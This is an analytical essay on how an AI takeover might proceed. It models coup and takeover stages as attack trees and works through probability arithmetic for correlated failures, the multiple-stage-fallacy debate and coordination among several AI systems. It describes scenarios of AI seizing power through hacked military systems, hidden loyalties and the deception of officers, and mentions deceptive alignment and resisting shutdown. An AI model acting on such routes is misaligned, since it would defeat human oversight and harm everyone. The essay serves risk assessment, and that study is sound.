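The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed although its leaders had overwhelming force. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They put tanks on the streets of Moscow and controlled state television. But they did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. He climbed onto a tank and called on people to resist, and the evening news showed him doing it. The commanders who were supposed to storm his headquarters held back, and the coup collapsed within three days.

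This is close to a removal test. The plotters had weapons, the state's money and its communications, and lacked only the compliance of the people who had to carry out their orders. More force would not have helped them. But they were also hesitant and badly organised, so the case doesn't show that a more skilful group would have failed. A coup seems to need a minimum of force, after which the result depends on what other people expect.

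Cyber access could also create those expectations. Forethought suggests that someone with powerful hacking tools could break into military communications and make a coup look unstoppable. If most officers took advice from the same AI system, whoever controlled it could have every copy tell them at the same moment that the coup had wide support. The gate would then be force AND (persuasion OR cyber access), and a skilled hacker with a small force might pass it. The deception would not last long, since officers can phone one another or check what is happening outside, but coups are often over within days.

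An AI takeover differs from a coup in ways that mostly make takeover look harder. Coup leaders ask soldiers to accept a different human ruler and otherwise carry on as before. Soldiers would probably be less willing to serve an AI system, unless it hid behind a human leader. A coup also captures only one country, while a system seeking lasting control of the world has to defeat, deter or disable every government strong enough to stop it. Deterrence may be the easiest of these. Karnofsky suggests that an AI headquarters, like many small countries today, could become able to do enough damage that people would hesitate to attack it. But deterrence would only protect the system's own territory, and it would still have to gain control of everyone else.

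### Replacing the people who might refuse

The officers who held back in Moscow illustrate a general limit on what capable technology can do by itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. In their medical example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs would still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, estimated that the wider transformation would take decades, with separate speed limits on inventing methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt them.

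In the newer article, Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the gap matters more in the later stages than in the early ones, because a system trying to govern a hostile population has no immediate test of whether it is succeeding, whereas a hacker can tell at once whether a break-in worked.

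Their argument is about how society adopts AI, so applying it to takeover is an inference, and it applies only in part. Some bottlenecks exist because people have to give permission. A system that ignores the law would not wait for a regulator, though breaking the rules might expose it. Other bottlenecks are physical, since factories take time to build and new equipment has to work outside a simulation. Even a very intelligent system would face these limits, and the wait would give people more time to discover it.

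Supporters of the opposite view reply that AI may replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. According to Forethought, even dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If robots and AI systems did all that work and obeyed one leader, nobody would be left to refuse. Forethought quotes an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1 an hour, although robots would need much more development to match people at every task.

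Forethought describes four ways of staging a coup with military AI:

- The armed forces deploy systems that obey one person even when the orders are illegal.
- Somebody builds a secret loyalty into the systems before the armed forces buy them.
- An attacker hacks the systems, perhaps using a flaw that many of them share.
- A group secretly designs and builds an army of its own.

The study is about people who use AI to seize power, but an AI system acting for itself could use the same openings. It might also let a human plotter seize power first. Forethought notes that someone could stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, and hold power until those systems took it for themselves.

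These scenarios change which routes a system needs. In the hacking scenario, cyber access might be enough for the decisive step, because it would provide both the weapons and the means of operating them. The secret loyalty scenario would require even less at the moment of the coup, since the system would already be in place. Building an army in secret would require money and factories, as well as people unless the factories could run without them. None of the four scenarios would require soldiers to change sides. The threshold is also lower than full automation, because if a few battalions can be enough, a few battalions' worth of machines might be too.

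However, the first three scenarios work only after governments have widely deployed autonomous weapons. Kapoor and colleagues expect large, cautious organisations to change slowly, and armed forces fit that description. Forethought agrees that militaries will be careful but thinks competition between countries will hurry them, so much of the disagreement is about timing. While people staff the armed forces, overcoming resistance requires their compliance, and an AI system that can neither persuade nor deceive them will probably fail. Once machines do that work, controlling the machines may be enough. An analyst should label this stage separately for each case and track how quickly armed forces move from the first to the second.

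### Holding power

Lasting control can mean several things, and some are much harder to achieve than others. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower people. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over what people do. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales concludes that the most radical forms would require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative.

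Takeover, as defined here, is closest to disenfranchisement, but people must also be unable to reverse it. A system might dominate a region for a year, or leave millions of people destitute, without meeting that standard. Counting those results as "holding power" makes the final stage look easier than it is.

An AI system that relies on human workers to hold power does not obviously need both money and persuasion, because each can partly replace the other. Rulers have paid people who disliked them and have inspired people they could not pay. But the system needs a lot of at least one, since with hacking alone it would have nobody to do the work. It also needs to know who is about to rebel, which probably takes access to communications or a great many informers, recruited through money or persuasion. The likely requirement is therefore (money OR persuasion) AND (cyber access OR informers).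 In principle, a system that cannot hack could still hold power, as human governments did long before computers.

Persuasion comes closer than money or hacking to being enough on its own. If people believed that the system should be in charge, they would supply it, give it access and report its enemies. Bales notes that AI systems could steer civilisation indirectly by shaping people's beliefs and preferences, and distinguishes this from disenfranchisement because people would still be making the decisions. Control that rests only on belief ends when enough people change their minds, so it may not count as takeover.

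Full automation would remove the need for workers. Forethought argues that strikes and civil disobedience might then have no effect, and that a ruler could replace even loyal supporters, which would make the regime unusually stable. Control of the machines could be enough to hold power as long as they could also mine, manufacture, repair and defend everything they depended on. This condition is very demanding because a complete supply chain is itself an AND gate with many inputs, and a shortage of one essential part could break the chain.

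Taking over also turns the system from an attacker, which can look for the easiest way in, into a defender. It then has to protect its power supply, factories, communications and software, while its opponents need to find only one weak point. In the contests described earlier, a defender of several targets needs a much larger budget than the attacker. The system may well have one, since it would control most of the world's resources. But its weakest ability matters more here than at any earlier stage, because opponents will learn what it is bad at and have years to exploit it.

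The judgements in the table are inferences. The confidence levels again refer to the choice of gate, and they are lower than for the early stages mainly because the evidence comes from people rather than AI systems.

| Function | Likely gate | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting help with ordinary physical tasks | OR: money or persuasion | General reasoning; people already do such work for employers they never meet | Fairly high |
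| Damaging equipment | Cyber access may be enough | Stuxnet and the blackouts in Ukraine | Moderate |
| Running industrial sites with human staff | Money, if the system can buy the site; otherwise cyber access AND (money OR persuasion) | General reasoning | Moderate |
| Recruiting people for risky, lasting cooperation | OR if any one recruit will do and refusals are harmless; AND if the plan needs particular people | Persuasion trials, which measured opinions and not risky acts | Low |
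| Overcoming resistance while people staff the armed forces | Some force AND other people's compliance, won by persuasion or deception | Coup data; Singh's account of coordination; the Soviet coup of 1991 | Moderate |
| Overcoming resistance after armed forces automate | Control of the machines may be enough, by hacking or hidden loyalty | Scenarios from Forethought and Christiano; no real cases | Low |
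| Holding power with a human workforce | (Money OR persuasion) AND a way to detect rebellion | History of human governments | Moderate |
| Holding power after full automation | Control of the machines AND a complete supply chain | Forethought's argument; general reasoning about supply | Low |

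## Calculating the chance and cost of a whole plan

After choosing the gates, an analyst can assign a cost and a probability to each basic step, then combine these up the tree to get the cost and probability of the whole plan. The rules for combining them are short, and they give wrong answers mainly when steps tend to succeed or fail together, or when one step feeds several parts of the tree.

### Costs and probabilities at each gate

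Suppose a stage would take an AI system 40 units of effort by money, 25 by cyber access and 60 by persuasion. Under an OR gate, any one route is enough, so the least effort needed is 25. Under an AND gate, the system needs all three routes, so the total is 40 + 25 + 60 = 125. Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* gives the general rule, which is to take the minimum over alternatives and the sum over steps that are all required.

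Other quantities work the same way with a different pair of operations. For example, the skill an attacker needs is the lowest level among alternative steps, and the highest level among steps that are all required. According to Mauw and Oostdijk, an analyst can correctly calculate upwards from the basic steps if the order and grouping of steps make no difference, and if the AND operation distributes over the OR operation. Costs meet this last condition. For example, adding 40 to the cheaper of 25 and 60 gives 65, which is also the cheaper of 40 + 25 and 40 + 60.

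The chance of passing an OR gate depends on how many routes the system tries. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 0.3 chance of working. A system that can try only one has a 0.3 chance of passing. If it tries all three and their results are independent, it fails only when every route fails, so its chance of passing is 1 − 0.7^3 = 0.657. An AND gate requires all three to work, so the chance is 0.3^3 = 0.027.

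| Quantity | OR gate | AND gate | Three routes: OR | Three routes: AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | Lowest cost | Sum of costs | 25 | 125 |
| Chance of the likeliest single attack | Highest chance | Product of chances | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| Chance if the system tries everything, with independent results | 1 minus the product of the chances of failure | Product of chances | 0.657 | 0.027 |

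A system that tries all three routes at once has a 0.657 chance of success, but it spends 125 in effort, not 25. It could spend less by trying one route at a time, starting with the one that takes the least effort and stopping when one works. Its average effort would then be 25 + 0.7 × 40 + 0.49 × 60 = 82.4. This assumes that a failed attempt on one route doesn't make the others less likely to work, which is doubtful if the failure alerts somebody.

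Under an AND gate, the system can stop at the first failure, so it spends an average of only 25 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.09 × 60 = 42.4 per attempt, although a complete success still costs 125. The system may therefore be able to retry a weakest-link stage at an average cost well below the full price, as long as nobody notices the failures.

The cheapest attack is not always the most likely to succeed. If hacking cost 25 and had a 0.3 chance of success, while persuasion cost 60 and had a 0.7 chance, a system with a budget of 50 would have to hack, and one with at least 60 would probably prefer persuasion. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show how to calculate a Pareto front, which here would be the list of attacks that no other attack beats on both cost and probability. That list is more useful than a single figure when nobody knows the system's budget.

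### When routes succeed or fail together

Routes are independent if success on one doesn't change the chance of success on the others. Without that assumption, knowing that each of three routes has a 0.3 chance of working gives only a wide range for the whole plan. The chance that all three work (the AND result) is between 0 and 0.3, because all three can't work more often than any one of them does. The chance that at least one works (the OR result) is between 0.3 and 0.9, because it can't be lower than the chance for any single route or higher than the sum of all three.

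A simple model of dependence has one hidden factor, the system's general strength. Suppose the system has a 0.3 chance of being strong. If it is strong, it has a 0.8 chance of succeeding on each route, and if it is weak, the chance is about 0.086. The overall chance of success on each route is still 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.086 ≈ 0.3, so an analyst who looked at the routes one at a time would see no difference from the independent case.

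Under the AND gate, the chance of success rises to 0.3 × 0.8^3 + 0.7 × 0.086^3 = 0.154, nearly six times the figure for independent successes. Under the OR gate, it falls from 0.657 to 0.463, because the successes are now concentrated in the cases where the system is strong.

| Assumption about the routes | All three work (AND) | At least two work | At least one works (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.027 | 0.216 | 0.657 |
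| Common factor, as above | 0.154 | 0.283 | 0.463 |
| All work or all fail | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| No two ever work together | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the parts of a stage tend to succeed or fail together, analysts who assume they are independent will usually underestimate the chance that a weakest-link stage succeeds and overestimate the chance that a best-shot stage does. The error is much larger for weakest-link stages.

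There are good reasons to expect such dependence. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do both astrophysics and category theory, even though evolution didn't select them for either. If AI systems have a similar general ability, a system that is excellent at hacking is also more likely to be good at earning money and persuading people, because all three require planning, learning from failure and predicting how others will react.

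Weak defences, like a strong attacker, can make the steps of a plan more likely to succeed together. A society that protects its computers badly may also be bad at checking customers and training staff. The steps are still unlikely to always succeed or fail together, since an AI can be better at some skills than others, as Claude Opus 4.5's uneven results in Air and colleagues' tests showed.

Dependence can also be negative, meaning that success on one route makes success on the others less likely. If a system has limited time, time spent on hacking leaves less for persuasion. A conspicuous theft may also make people more suspicious of strangers with unusual requests. In those cases, a calculation that assumes the routes are independent overestimates the chance of success at an AND gate.

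Much of this dependence comes from what the analyst doesn't know. In the example, the system is either strong or weak, and its chance of getting all three routes to work is either 0.512 or less than 0.001. The average, 0.154, describes neither case. The possibility that the system is strong accounts for almost all of that average, but for only about two thirds of the OR figure. For a weakest-link stage, the analyst would therefore learn more by finding out whether the system is strong or weak than by refining the estimate for each route.

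### Steps that feed more than one stage

Suppose an early stage needs any one of the three routes and a later stage needs all of them, and a route that works in the early stage also works in the later one. Each route again has an independent 0.3 chance of working. An analyst who treats the stages separately calculates a 0.657 chance of passing the early stage and a 0.027 chance of passing the later one, multiplies them, and reports a 0.018 chance for the whole plan.

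The right answer is 0.027. Whenever all three routes work, at least one of them works, so any system that can pass the later stage has already passed the early one. Multiplying by 0.657 counts the same successes twice. With the common factor from the previous example, the same mistake gives 0.463 × 0.154 = 0.071, less than half the true figure of 0.154.

The same error affects cost calculations. If the system pays for each route once and uses it in both stages, the plan costs 125, but adding the costs of the two stages gives 25 + 125 = 150. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give a smaller example, in which an attacker must pass two OR gates. The attacker can pass the first with step A, which costs 3, or step B, which costs 2, and the second with step B or step C, which costs 4. Working upwards counts step B twice and gives 2 + 2 = 4, but the attacker needs to take it only once, so the actual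 cost is 2.

The method fails because each gate passes only a number up the tree. The number 0.657 doesn't show which routes worked, so an analyst at the top can't tell that the two stages depend on the same routes.

A shared step can also make a plan look too likely. Suppose each of the four steps in the earlier formula for obtaining computing power, weights AND (rent OR take OR be given), has an independent 0.3 chance. If the weights appear once, above the OR gate, the plan's chance is 0.3 × 0.657 = 0.197. If the analyst instead writes the weights into each of the three branches and treats the three copies as independent, the calculated chance rises to 1 − (1 − 0.09)^3 = 0.246. In this case, redrawing the tree so that the weights appear only once fixes the error.

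Before correcting for a shared step, the analyst has to check that the system performs it only once. Mauw and Oostdijk let the same step occur several times in an attack, and each repetition adds to the total cost. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues count it once. Which method fits depends on the plan. One break-in at a cloud company might supply computing power throughout the plan, while hacking a factory later would take a second break-in with its own cost and its own chance of failure. The second attempt would still not be independent of the first, because both rely on the same hacking ability.

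Ability scores like those used for the invented two-stage plan don't have this problem, because they combine by minimum and maximum. Counting the same score twice doesn't change the result, since the lower of 3 and 3 is still 3. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that working upwards remains correct for a class of measures that includes these scores. An analyst can therefore score a system's abilities this way even on a tree with shared steps, and needs a more careful method only for costs and probabilities.

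The careful methods can be slow. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every such tree. In the worst case, the work can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For trees without shared steps, the work grows only in proportion to the tree's size.

Shared steps rarely make a takeover tree impractical to calculate. An analyst can list every combination of success and failure for the shared steps, calculate the rest of the tree for each, and take the average weighted by probability. Three shared steps give 2^3 = 8 combinations, which an analyst can work through on paper in an afternoon, and 20 give about a million, which a computer can handle. For larger trees, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use binary decision diagrams, which branch on one step at a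 time and merge branches that lead to the same outcomes. These diagrams are usually compact but can grow exponentially. They save more time by calculating separately any part of the tree that shares no steps with the rest.

### A bowtie estimate of loss of control

A June 2026 preprint estimates the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram with loss of control in the middle, six threats on the left, six consequences on the right, and barriers along each path. A simulation with 1,000 runs gave a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

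For each threat, the preprint multiplies the chance that the threat arises by the chance that each barrier fails. One threat is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well only until it can safely pursue other aims. The central values are 0.2 for the threat arising and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 for its three barriers failing, which gives 0.027, or 2.7%. Using central values, the six paths add up to about 12.4%, close to the simulated median.

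Adding the paths' probabilities gives an exact total only if no two paths ever occur together, as the preprint assumes. But an AI that deceives its developers may well also seek power and resist being switched off, which the diagram treats as separate threats. If the six paths were independent, the chance of at least one would be 11.8%, so the overlap would hardly change the total. If they tended strongly to occur together, the total could be much lower, though never below 2.7%, the chance of the most likely path.

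Assuming that barriers fail independently has the opposite and larger effect of lowering the estimate. For deceptive alignment, the chance that all three barriers fail is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.135 if they are independent. If one cause, such as an AI clever enough to fool every test, defeated all three, the chance could be as high as 0.45. The path would then contribute 9% instead of 2.7%. Making the same change in all six paths would raise their sum to about 38%.

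The left side of the diagram has 17 places for barriers but only 11 different barriers, and every path shares at least one with another path. Scalable alignment techniques (methods for keeping increasingly capable AI to its intended goals) and limits on computing power and model size each protect against three of the six threats. If scalable alignment works worse than expected, three paths become more dangerous at once.

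The simulation leaves this out because it draws its uncertain inputs independently. A high value for one tends to offset a low value for another, so the total varies less. The sum of six independent, equally uncertain quantities has a standard deviation about 2.4 times that of each one, compared with six times if they rise and fall together. *Covering Unknown Correlations in Bayesian Priors by Inflating Uncertainties* (2025) makes the general point that the correlation an analyst assumes between inputs can strongly affect the uncertainty they report.

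The preprint's sensitivity test shows that its 90% interval is too narrow. Setting all six threats to their lowest plausible values gives 8.2%, and setting them to their highest gives 17.9%, both far outside that interval. Recalculating from the published ranges, with all inputs rising and falling together, gives an interval of roughly 6% to 23%, more than five times as wide as the preprint's. Assuming that all inputs move together is extreme, so the right width is probably between the two. Even the wider interval does not account for the possibility that barriers fail together, which would raise the whole estimate.

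The preprint acknowledges that it may underestimate correlated failures, but it still treats the narrow interval as a sign of robustness. The interval is narrow mostly because the calculation assumes that failures are independent. Many of the inputs are also loose inferences, and for several barriers the preprint notes that no source gives the failure rate directly. The 12.8% is a reasonable summary of those inputs, but they are too uncertain to establish the risk to within two percentage points.

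### The dispute over multiplying stages

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to estimate AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. Much of the debate concerns *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which breaks the risk by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
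|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the strategic situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
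| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith raised the estimate to over 10% in May 2022 and stressed that it was unstable, since low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%. AI has advanced quickly since then, and the first two premises now look much more likely. Setting both to 100% and keeping the other four figures gives about 10%.

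Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that this way of reasoning can make almost anything look improbable. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. When Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

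Yudkowsky identifies three errors. When people estimate the chance of a later stage, they fail to assume that the earlier stages succeeded and update accordingly. They overlook other ways of reaching the goal. They also prefer middling probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the product.

The common-factor example shows how large the first error can be. The first route has a 0.3 chance of working. If it works, the system is probably strong, so the chance for a second route rises to 0.66. If that works too, the chance for a third rises to 0.78. The correct chance that all three work is therefore 0.3 × 0.66 × 0.78 = 0.154, but an analyst who kept using 0.3 would get 0.027. Anyone who had watched Trump pass four stages should have raised their estimate for the rest in the same way.

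The effect grows with the number of stages. Suppose each of the five takeover stages has a 50% chance of success. If the stages are independent, the whole plan has a 3% chance. But suppose there is a 30% chance that the system is strong enough to pass each stage with 90% probability, and a 70% chance that it is weaker and passes each with about 33% probability. Each stage still has a 50% chance overall, but the plan's chance rises to 18%.

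Conditioning on earlier success doesn't always raise the estimate for a later stage. A system that reaches the later stages may have shown its strength, but it may also have alerted its opponents. An estimate for overcoming resistance should therefore specify whether the earlier stages succeeded in secret.

Missed alternatives are OR branches left out of the calculation, and they can be hard to spot even afterwards. Yudkowsky thought they had played no critical part in Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination chances. But Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a contested convention.

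Analysts who prefer middling probabilities distort the estimate most when a plan has many easy steps. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90%. If an analyst gives each step 90% to avoid sounding overconfident, the result falls to about 35%. Dividing a stage into more steps should not change its probability, so the analyst can check the result by also estimating the stage as a whole and comparing the two figures.

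Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and that no alternative path was likely enough to matter. He concedes that it is hard to imagine properly what one would believe after several surprising successes. An earlier version had put too much weight on "other" causes of failure, which he later corrected.

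Kaufman defends the general method as a way to avoid being too optimistic about plans. Businesses use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase, and Kaufman reports that it beats guessing the final figure directly. That is fair evidence for staged estimates, but businesses can measure each step on many customers, and nobody has such data for takeover. Kaufman also notes that two alleged failures are too few to show whether the method generally helps or hurts. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the name blurs the difference between making these errors and merely using stages. This seems right, because multiplying correct conditional probabilities always gives the correct answer.

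In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) argues that survival, rather than ruin, requires many things to go right. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisations that build advanced AI have to act on the solution, and the wider world has to give them the time and freedom to do so. Soares argues that a failure in any one of these leads to ruin, which he considers more than 90% likely.

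This argument is open to the same three errors in reverse. Suppose survival needs three things, each with a 50% chance. Survival then has a 12.5% chance if they are independent and a 50% chance if they always succeed or fail together. Soares accepts that the requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, and that success on one can partly make up for failure on another. But that competence looks low to Soares, who cites the American response to COVID-19 and remains pessimistic. The conclusion therefore depends more on this judgement about competence than on the number of requirements.

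A commenter on the post, titotal, noticed that its premises don't include the claim that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. In attack-tree terms, ruin needs a failure of prevention AND a takeover plan that works, and Soares's OR gate covers only the failure of prevention. If such a failure were 90% likely and the resulting AI had a 30% chance of taking over, the risk would be 27%. It would approach 90% only if takeover were nearly certain after a failure. Rob Bensinger, who edited the post, replied that human intelligence is poor by the standards of what is possible, citing the board game Go, where AI went from first beating a human professional to being unbeatable by any of them in about a year. That is a reason to expect very capable systems, but a takeover, unlike a game of Go, could fail because suppliers, soldiers or police refuse to cooperate.

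The arithmetic also explains less of the disagreement than one would expect from the argument about fallacies. Carlsmith gives a version with three premises: such systems become feasible (65%), they are hard to align (35%), and they disempower humanity (20%). These multiply to about 5%. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Both use the same structure, so the gap comes entirely from the probabilities. They differ most on whether misaligned systems would disempower humanity, which is where the later stages of a takeover plan matter most.

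Soares would answer that the structure influenced the inputs, because people who break catastrophe into stages tend to doubt each one. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by using fewer premises and by stating them as conditions for things going well, but he conceded that these checks probably did little because he was already used to the original six. Soares recommends listing what catastrophe requires and what survival requires, then revising the two lists until they agree. An analyst could do the same for takeover by estimating the chance that the plan succeeds and, separately, the chance that people stop it. If the two don't add to 100%, at least one is wrong.

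Carlsmith replies to Soares that some claims do require many things to be true, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. An argument should have as many stages as the event requires, and a factor that strongly affects several stages should be its own premise. Silver, for example, could have first asked whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner. For a takeover plan, one would first ask how capable the system is and how well people are watching it, and then estimate the probability of each stage.

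## Plans shared among several AI systems

The calculations so far assume the plan is the work of one AI system. If several systems share a plan, each has to decide whether to take part, so the incentives facing Hirshleifer's separate contributors matter again.

### Who does the work

Free riding means enjoying a result while leaving the effort and risk to others. The payoffs in *Excludability* (Croson, Fatas and colleagues, 2015) show why some rules make free riding more tempting. Students in teams of four kept any money they did not contribute, and each also received twice the team's output. The output was the average, the lowest or the highest contribution, depending on the version.

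If the others are contributing, a member earns more by free riding under the best-shot rule, but not under the weakest-link rule. Under best-shot, if one member contributes 10 cents, all four receive 20. The contributor gains 10 cents, the other three gain 20 cents for doing nothing, and a second contribution of 10 cents would be wasted. Under weakest-link, a member who gives nothing while the others give 10 cents cuts everyone's payment to zero, including their own. That member would gain 10 cents by matching the others.

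Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern in experiments with pairs of players who moved in turn. When both players instead submitted sealed bids at the same time, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

In Varian's model, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the limit on effort under weakest-link, while only the party with the highest ratio makes any effort under best-shot. Suppose, as an example not taken from Varian, that a plan succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort by any party under weakest-link and the highest under best-shot. A party that values success at v and has a cost of c per unit of effort will want to add effort until the chance of success reaches 1 − c/v.

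Suppose three AI systems have v/c ratios of 2, 4 and 8. A best-shot plan has an 87.5% chance of success, because the third system supplies all the effort. A weakest-link plan has at most a 50% chance, because the first system won't put in enough effort to raise it further. Adding a fourth system with a ratio of 1.25 would cut the weakest-link figure to 20% and leave the best-shot figure unchanged. If the fourth system's ratio were 20 instead, the best-shot figure would rise to 95% and the weakest-link figure would stay at 50%.

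New members weaken a weakest-link plan only if they might be less willing to do their part than the existing ones. Varian shows that the number of parties doesn't affect the result when they are all identical. Ten copies of one AI system with the same goal may therefore cooperate much more reliably than ten different systems.

This analysis assumes that every system benefits if the takeover succeeds. If the systems have rival goals, a takeover by one may be a disaster for the others, so the others have no reason to let it happen. At the other extreme, copies that care only about the same outcome don't mind which of them bears the burden, and they behave more like a single actor.

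### Why large groups settle for low effort

Even parties who want the same thing can fail at a weakest-link task. In the minimum-effort game, each player chooses a level of effort and receives twice the lowest level anyone chose, minus their own level. If everybody chooses 10, each receives 10. If one player chooses 0, those who chose 10 lose 10 each. When all players choose the same level, nobody gains by changing their choice alone, so a group can get stuck at a low level.

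van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had people play a game of this kind repeatedly. Groups of 14 to 16 people fell to the lowest effort within a few rounds, while most pairs who stayed together reached the highest. Gillet and Van Vugt report that later experiments also found good results with three players, but not in larger groups. The players had no conflict of interest to explain the failures. As Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, points out, they were uncertain only about what the others would choose.

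Uncertainty about the other players matters more as the group grows. Suppose each of them independently chooses 10 with probability q, and otherwise chooses 0. In a group of n, choosing 10 has an expected payoff of 20q^(n−1) − 10, so it beats choosing 0 only if q^(n−1) is above 1/2. That requires q to be above 50% with one partner and above about 93% with nine. An AI system asked to join a weakest-link plan with nine others would therefore need to be very sure that each of them would do its part, even if all ten wanted the plan to succeed.

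### Language models in the same games

Language models do better than people at the minimum-effort game. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in ten-player games with effort levels from 0 to 10. The models came close to the best joint outcome 64% of the time, whereas people usually drift down to an average effort of about 3 or 4. In a public-goods game, where contributions add up and each player gains by holding back, the models came close to the best outcome only 2.4% of the time. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models consistently chose efficient effort levels in minimum-effort games and outscored people.

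Kumar and colleagues found no credible effect of group size across their six games, but they tested a narrow range of sizes, and the models had only points to lose. The results suggest that human failure in large groups is not a safe guide to how AI systems would behave, but they provide little evidence that systems would trust one another with a plan that could get them shut down.

Models coordinate less well when they need to take different roles. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games without communication, telling each that the other players were running the same model. On the paper's scale, 0 is a standard game-theory benchmark for players who can't coordinate and 1 is the best joint result. The two strongest models scored well above 0 in nearly all the two-player games. In games where both players gained by choosing different actions,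 several weaker models scored below −0.5, probably because identical reasoning led both copies to the same choice.

In a best-shot task, ideally one party acts while the rest save their effort. In Sinishaw and colleagues' best-shot team game, none of the 11 open-weight models scored above 0. All 11 did in a threshold game, where each team needed enough members to act, although most of that advantage disappeared when players had three actions instead of two. The researchers left the two strongest models out of the team games because of cost, so better models may already handle such tasks well.

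### Ten systems with a 5% chance each

Suppose each of ten AI systems has a 5% chance of acting on a takeover plan. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and the chance that all ten act is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If they are identical copies that always decide alike, both chances are 5%. As with the routes within one system, dependence makes a plan that needs every system (an AND gate) more likely to go ahead and a plan that needs only one (an OR gate) less likely.

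| How the ten systems decide | At least one acts | All ten act |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| In five pairs, with each pair deciding as one | 23% | About 1 in 3 million |
| In two groups of five, with each group deciding as one | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| With a possible shared flaw | 17% | 1.4% |
| Always alike | 5% | 5% |

The shared-flaw row is based on an assumed 4% chance that training has given all ten systems the same fault. Each system acts with 90% probability if the fault is present and about 1.5% if it is absent, so its overall chance of acting is still 5%. But the chance that all ten act rises from nearly zero to more than 1%, even though the fault is probably absent.

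For copies of one model, the effect of running more of them depends on what the 5% chance of acting means. It might mean that any copy acts in one situation out of twenty. Copies in different situations are then nearly independent, and the chance that at least one of 100 acts is about 99%. But the 5% might instead describe people's uncertainty about whether the model would ever act. In that case, running more copies hardly changes the chance that one acts, but if one does, the others probably will too.

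Philosophers call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic one effectively decides for all of them, even if the others judge the situation better. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a takeover attempt is worthwhile for a system only if its chance of success is above 20%, and the true chance is 10%. A system that judges correctly will not try. If each of ten systems has an independent 5% chance of overestimating its odds badly enough to try, there is a 40% chance of at least one attempt, but only a 4–5% chance of a successful takeover. Adding more systems would mainly add badly judged attempts, which could do great harm even if they failed.

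Adding systems does not always make an attempt more likely, because each may wait for another to take the risk. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose success adds 4 to every system's payoff, acting subtracts 1 from the payoff of the system that acts, and one volunteer guarantees success. If the systems can't agree on who should act and all act with the same probability, each is indifferent between acting and waiting when the chance that nobody else acts is 1/4. With two systems, each then acts with 75% probability, and the chance that neither does is 6%. With ten, each acts with only 14% probability, and the chance that nobody does rises to 21%. The 40% figure therefore holds only if a system's willingness to act doesn't fall when it knows that others could act instead.

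### How alike real systems are

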